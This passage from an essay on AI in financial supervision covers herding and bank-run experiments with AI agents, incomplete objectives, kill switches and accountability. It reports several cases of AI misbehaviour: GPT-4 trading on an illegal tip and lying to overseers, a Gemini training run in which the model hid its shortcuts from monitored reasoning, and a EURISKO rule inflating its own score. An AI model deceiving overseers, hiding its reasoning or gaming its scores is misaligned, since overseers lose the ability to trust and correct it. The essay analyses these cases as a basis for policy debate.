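Haoyang Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who discussed the paper at a conference, objected that almost all the information available to AI is public. In the experiment, each trader receives a separately drawn signal, so traders who follow their own signals will often disagree. If every bank's AI reads the same news and company accounts, banks that follow their own signals will all do the same thing. In the earlier formula, the experiment sets the correlation between the signals' errors to zero, whereas the three authors worry that it is high. Hansen and Lee concede that the signals could become more alike if firms also use AI to interpret the news.

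Liu also noted that the human results are from before 2009, so today's professionals might behave differently. Liu asked, too, whether the models avoid herding only because finance experts taught them to during training.

One of Hansen and Lee's extra tests comes closer to the three authors' concern. They changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and explained this to the models. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, without copying anyone. If every trader in a real market had used that model, they would all have made the same mistake at once, and the test with neutral colours would not have revealed it. Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd under the new colours, which brought herding in the second market to about 9% of the four models' decisions. Claude 3.7 was not affected, so newer models may avoid these mistakes,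 but they could share others that nobody has thought to test for.

Investors can protect themselves a little if they know that others use the same AI. Ten purchases by people who asked the same model may amount to only one piece of evidence, so a sensible investor would give them less weight than ten independent decisions. That makes investors less likely to follow the crowd, but it doesn't help those who have already taken the model's advice.

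### Two kinds of AI in a run on a fund

Anand and colleagues studied a setting in which investors have good reason to care what others do. Fifty investors own a fund, and thirty of them can either take out 1 now or stay for a later payment. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays expects

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where θ measures the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if everyone else stays too, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 leave. Below θ = 0.5 it is best to leave whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 it is best to stay. In between, everyone leaving and everyone staying are both stable outcomes.

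The first group of AI investors used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error from the payoffs it receives. When the later payment was certain for a given θ and *W*, they behaved sensibly and all stayed once θ was above about 0.56. Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default, so that the fund paid double with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payment was unchanged, but now all the Q-learning investors left whenever θ was below about 0.85, which is well into the range where staying was the better choice.

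The cause is the way Q-learning updates its estimates. After each round in which an investor stays, it revises the value of staying:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × latest payoff

At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Five defaults in a row would cut the investor's estimate to about 0.94, below the certain payment of 1, and it would start to leave. Because it experiments less and less as training goes on, it would then rarely stay and receive the payoffs that could correct its estimate. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. A default also hits every investor who stayed, so they all learn the same wrong lesson at the same time without copying one another.

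The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the investors no longer left when staying was clearly better. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, state the finding more broadly, saying that investors all redeem even when fundamentals are strong, and mention default risk only when explaining it. The finding is best read with that condition in mind, although real funds can lose money.

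The second group consisted of copies of the language model DeepSeek R1. They worked out the average payoff from the description they were given, so default risk made almost no difference to them. They all left when the economy was weak and all stayed when it was strong. In the middle range they split, even though they had identical instructions. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone, so they stayed. Others gave equal odds to each choice or prepared for the worst, so they left. Economic theory doesn't predict a single outcome in this range, and small numerical differences between runs were enough to change the model's choice.

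This counts against the simplest version of the three authors' argument, because copies of the same model with the same information didn't always make the same decision. But the copies disagreed only when there were two reasonable answers. When the calculation had one answer, they all found it, and a bank's risk model is usually meant to produce a single number.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, found much less stable behaviour. In each of twelve rounds, fifteen depositors, all using the same language model, chose whether to keep their money in a bank or withdraw it. The bank could survive if they stayed. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of the runs, including every run with four of the models. When depositors could form coalitions and promise to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%.

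Much of the difference from the DeepSeek result probably comes from the set-up. Anand and colleagues' investors decided once, whereas these depositors could see the bank getting weaker and had new chances to panic. Fu and colleagues also chose conditions in which failure was a real possibility. They asked each depositor for a probability of withdrawing, and a computer used it to draw the actual decision. A depositor who gives a probability of only 5% every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds. The 77% therefore weakens the claim that language models are naturally calm investors, but it is not a forecast for real banks.

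### The missing supervisor

These experiments are all about investors or depositors, and none includes a supervisor that approves the banks' risk models or tells them which method to use. They therefore leave half of the three authors' claim untested. An AI supervisor could make banks more alike, as the authors expect, but it could also detect that too many banks rely on the same model and ask some to change.

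Some evidence suggests that variety would help. In a setting without default risk, Anand and colleagues gave each Q-learning investor a slightly different signal about the economy. The investors near the tipping point no longer all left together, though more of them left than theory predicts. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on which types of AI firms use, which would be a first step towards measuring how much the firms' AI has in common.

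Whether a supervisor acts on such data depends on its job. A micro BoB that checks each bank's model separately can measure the size of that bank's errors (σ² in the formula) and will rate the most accurate model highest. Measuring the correlation *r* requires comparing errors across banks. If micro BoB isn't given that task, it could improve every bank's model while raising the risk to the system, without breaking any of its rules.

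## Could an AI supervisor be trusted, held to account and switched off?

If a micro BoB improved every bank's model but made the financial system riskier, it would still be following its instructions. The problem would be that the instructions were incomplete, and Macrae and his co-authors doubt that anyone can write a complete set.

### The harm that nobody mentioned

In 2017 Danielsson and colleagues reduced the difficulty to a line of algebra. An authority tells a machine to choose the action *x* that makes *f*(*x*) as small as possible. What people really want to keep small is

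*U*(*x*, *z*) = *f*(*x*) + *z*

where *z* is some other harm. Perhaps nobody had thought of *z*, or perhaps it was too complicated to spell out. If the best way to reduce *f*(*x*) also increases *z*, nothing in the machine's instructions tells it to stop.

Here is how this could happen in banking, using invented numbers. Let *f* be the expected cost of bank failures and *z* the damage to small firms that can no longer borrow, both in billions of pounds.

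| Action | *f* (bank failures) | *z* (lost lending) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rules alone | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Ask banks for a little more capital | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Push banks out of lending to small firms | 4 | 12 | 16 |

A more thorough search can make things worse when the objective is incomplete. Here the machine picks the third action because 4 is the lowest figure available to it. A cruder machine whose search missed the third action would have picked the second, which is the best of the three.

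The three authors argue that a human regulator who starts with the same objective will learn along the way that *z* matters and change course. Their own historical examples suggest that this can take a long time. In the Great Depression, the Federal Reserve worried about inflation and encouraging recklessness, and ignored deflation and failing banks. Before 2007, central banks concentrated on monetary policy and neglected financial stability. In both cases, officials changed their objectives only after enormous damage.

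Writing *z* into the instructions is hard. Daníelsson and colleagues ask how a macro AI should weigh losses that fall on richer and poorer people. Authorities are also deliberately vague, because a bank that knew exactly when the state would rescue it would take more risk. This is less of a problem for Micro BoB, since the rulebook supplies most of its objective.

### The fleet that sank its own ships

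Macrae and his co-authors' favourite example is a war game, but their accounts of it differ. In 2017 they described a "widely repeated story" about an unnamed US naval AI that found a convoy too slow and sank the slowest ships. In the VoxEU column, they named the program EURISKO and said it beat all its human competitors this way. In the 2022 article, they credited it with three successive victories.

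EURISKO's creator, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, gave a different account. In *The Nature of Heuristics II* (1983), he describes a ship that, when damaged, fired on itself and sank so as not to reduce the fleet's agility. In this account the ship was damaged, not just slow, and the tactic was one of several loopholes that opened up when the organisers changed the rules for 1982. Agility can't explain EURISKO's first win, in 1981, either. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, heavy armour made most of the 96 ships in that year's fleet slow and clumsy. They won by outnumbering opponents who had about twenty ships each. EURISKO won again in 1982, and Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if it entered and won a third time.

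The corrections affect the argument. Lenat entered the tournament to win it, reviewed the program's output in the mornings, and gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. Having a ship sink itself was therefore consistent with his wishes. No real sailors were aboard, and the game did not score crew deaths.

Johnson reports another episode that fits the formula better. EURISKO gave each of its rules of thumb a score for usefulness, and Lenat noticed one new rule whose score kept rising. The rule did nothing useful except look for the most valuable new ideas in the program and enter its own name as their creator. Here the score was *f*, but Lenat wanted useful discoveries. A supervisory AI scored on the number of risks it reported could go wrong in the same way, by reporting risks that the banks had already fixed.

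All this describes a machine that maximises a fixed formula, which is a poor description of the language models of 2026. They take instructions in ordinary words, and they have learned from a large amount of human writing that small firms need credit and that admirals should not sink their own fleets. An official could tell one to keep banks sound without starving small firms of loans, and it could probably identify many other harms to avoid. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, report that ChatGPT gives a sensible and nuanced answer about admirals sinking their own ships, but they wonder whether it would have done so if the EURISKO story had not been in its training data.

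However, an AI may still cause a harm it has been told to avoid. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, who told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip about a share. The model traded on the tip and lied to its overseers about it. GPT-4 is old, and one experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen. But the instructions had included *z*, so adding more instructions would not obviously have helped.

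### Why the kill switch might not work

The three authors wrote in their column that "trust creeps up on us." They suspected that twenty years earlier most people would have refused to manage their money online, yet by 2020 people were trusting their lives to machines that fly aircraft and control surgical robots. They expect trust in BoB to grow in the same way. It does well at small tasks and costs less than the experts it replaces, so the authority gives it larger ones. After BoB has performed well for some years, the authority sees less reason to pay for people who could do the work without it, or for plans in case it fails.

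Daníelsson and colleagues imagine a crisis in which officials see BoB doing something no human would do. By then, they may not be able to understand its model of the financial system. They believe the AI has misunderstood their objectives, but they can get information and exert control only through the AI itself. Switching it off could disrupt critical systems in ways they can't foresee. The column therefore concludes that "Macro BoB needs a kill switch, but probably will not get one."

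A simple calculation, which is not the authors' own, shows how a switch can exist and still be useless. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is making a grave mistake, *D* the damage if it carries on with that mistake, and *S* the cost of switching it off. Officials should switch it off if *qD* is greater than *S*, or

*q* > *S* / *D*

Suppose *D* is £20 billion. If an experienced team is ready to take over, *S* might be £1 billion, and officials should switch the AI off once they think a grave mistake is more than 5% likely. If the team has gone and *S* has risen to £12 billion, they should wait until a grave mistake is more than 60% likely. By then it may be too late, even though the off switch was available throughout.

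An AI that prevented most small accidents would also change how banks behave. Minsky warned that after years without trouble banks borrow more, until a shock that they could once have absorbed ruins them. Daníelsson, Valenzuela and Zer found evidence for this in historical data in 2018. The AI would give banks more years of calm and more reason to believe that somebody had risk under control, so they would add to the danger while the authority was dismantling its defences.

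The claim that trust leads to dismantling is a forecast about how institutions behave, and one of the authors' examples counts against it. Aircraft have flown largely on autopilot for decades, yet airlines still carry pilots and make them practise for emergencies. A central bank could likewise run regular drills with BoB switched off, which would keep *S* low. It could also take advice from several AI systems, trained on different data and bought from different vendors, as Danielsson and Uthemann recommend. But both measures cost money every year, and saving money was a large part of the reason for adopting BoB.

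A more independent view comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. The committee's report, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), ranks eleven existing features of AI that could worsen systemic risk by importance. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first. Overreliance and excessive trust come fourth, for much the same reason that Macrae and co-authors give: good results in calm times, or in one kind of task, lead people to trust AI in conditions or tasks it can't handle. The ranking is a matter of judgement, and the report cites the 2022 article, so the agreement is not entirely independent. Cecchetti and colleagues also used AI for the kind of small, safe task with which trust in BoB would start. Google's NotebookLM drafted the report's executive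 summary, which they then edited extensively.

In a shorter note of January 2026, Cecchetti and colleagues add a danger that the three authors hardly discuss: trust can vanish too fast. People are quick to abandon an algorithm once they see it make a mistake. If an authority's AI had approved the risk models of fifty banks and somebody then found a flaw in it, all fifty approvals would be in doubt at once. Officials might readily switch it off, but they would have nothing to replace it with.

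### Who answers for the decision?

Suppose a supervisor's AI orders a bank to sell a third of its bonds, the sale proves needless, and the bank goes to court. Danielsson and Uthemann ask who is accountable for such a decision and how the bank could challenge it. The AI may be unable to explain its decision in terms the bank, the supervisor or the judge can follow. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that many enforcement procedures depend on identifying a legally responsible person, and it is unclear how anyone would punish code.

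Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that an AI can remain only an adviser to the officials who decide, because an authority that has come to depend on its advice may have no choice but to accept it. The workload alone could have this effect. An official who signs 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and would be legally responsible for decisions the machine had really made. It might be more honest to hold senior officials responsible for choosing the system, testing it and setting its limits. The bank could then sue those officials, but it would still need to know the reasons for the order.

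In a severe crisis, governments may have to change or bypass the law, or make some people pay to rescue others. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that only political leaders have the legitimacy to do this. Their argument would apply even if the AI's plan were the best available and everybody understood it.

When the three authors first wrote about trust, they saw no obvious way to question an AI as a committee questions its experts. They noted that Go grandmasters have to debate AlphaZero's moves among themselves because AlphaZero can't explain them. Language models have removed that obstacle because they can explain a decision at any length and answer follow-up questions. But their explanations may leave out what actually drove the decision.

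*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An authority that marked down its AI for giving awkward reasons could likewise get cleaner but less informative explanations.

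People also give reasons that are not their real ones, but courts can still review their decisions. A judge reviewing a fine only has to check whether the stated reasons follow from the rules and the evidence. The same check works when an AI's stated reason is that a bank's capital was 7.6% of its weighted loans and the rule required 8%. An authority can also run the same case through the AI again with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes, which it can't do with an official. These checks suit micro BoB well. They help much less with macro BoB, because there may be no rule for when to close a market and no second crisis in which to find out whether the decision was right.

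Cecchetti and colleagues see opacity as a threat to stability as well as to fairness. They rank it sixth, and include under it the deliberate use of AI to hide things. In their January note, they compare this with the insurer AIG, whose exposures in 2008 were mostly invisible even to the firms that traded with it. When AIG got into trouble, those firms hurried to close their positions.

### One gap is enough

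Traders and banks also look for gaps in the rules, or in the supervisor's attention, and profit from them. Macrae and his co-authors call this optimisation against the system, and EURISKO is a better example of it than of misplaced trust. Here the tournament's organisers correspond to the supervisor, and Lenat's program to the bank. EURISKO used warships as fuel tenders so that fresh ships could swap places with damaged ones. It also built fighters that needed no carrier to bring them to the battle. The organisers banned or weakened both tricks, but Lenat says their changes created more loopholes than they removed.

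The two sides have unequal tasks. A supervisor has to watch the whole system, while an opponent has to find one gap that is large enough to matter. Suppose there are 500 possible gaps and the supervisor closes each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays open is

1 − *p*⁵⁰⁰

which is over 99% when *p* is 99%, and still 39% when *p* is 99.9%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a supervisor that is excellent on average may not be good enough.

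Banks can also create new gaps. Danielsson and colleagues compare banks with drivers who take advantage of a cautious self-driving car. The drivers gain a place in the queue and do little harm, but banks can in effect build new roads that are ever harder for the car to navigate, by inventing products that spread a risk across several agencies' territories. Several banks, each too small to attract attention, may find the same gap, and they may not need to conspire. The 2022 article cites an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. The owner only has to set such an algorithm to maximise profit.

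A predictable supervisor makes the search easier. If BoB always intervenes when its measure of a bank's risk passes some secret level between 0 and 1,000, a bank can test 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result. Each test halves the range, so ten tests locate the level to within about one point, and the bank can then stay just below it. Real tests would be slower and might bring a reprimand, but language models could remove most of the delay and risk. Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks and authorities to buy their AI from the same few vendors. A bank with access to the supervisor's model could privately try different versions of its case until one passed.

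Human supervisors are predictable too, as the three authors concede, and banks have gamed them for as long as there have been rules. The authors claim only that an AI will be easier to predict, because it is more consistent than people, whose judgement varies between officials and under stress. An AI also gives the authority a new defence, because it can search a draft rule for gaps as a bank's AI would and find some of them before the rule comes into force.

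The standard way to avoid being predicted is to respond at random, but the column gives two reasons why this would fail for BoB. First, regulation has to be fair and transparent, and a bank would rightly object if it were fined while a rival in the same position was spared at random. Second, the designers would have to choose the probabilities, and banks could work these out by watching enough decisions. Other common defences, such as keeping the AI secret or changing it constantly, conflict with the need for public rules that change slowly. Having to explain its decisions would make BoB even easier to predict, because each time it gave one bank a reason, the others would learn a little more about how it decides.

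The second reason is weaker than it looks, because random checks can deter a bank that knows the odds exactly. If a forbidden trade earns £2 million, the fine is £10 million and BoB inspects one trade in four, the expected fine is £2.5 million, so the trade isn't worth making. This is fair as long as every bank faces the same odds of inspection and the same penalty for breaking the rule. The objection is strong against random verdicts but not against random inspections, which would suit micro BoB. Macro BoB could make less use of them, because its most important decisions, such as whether to save a particular bank, are rare, and no government would leave them to chance.
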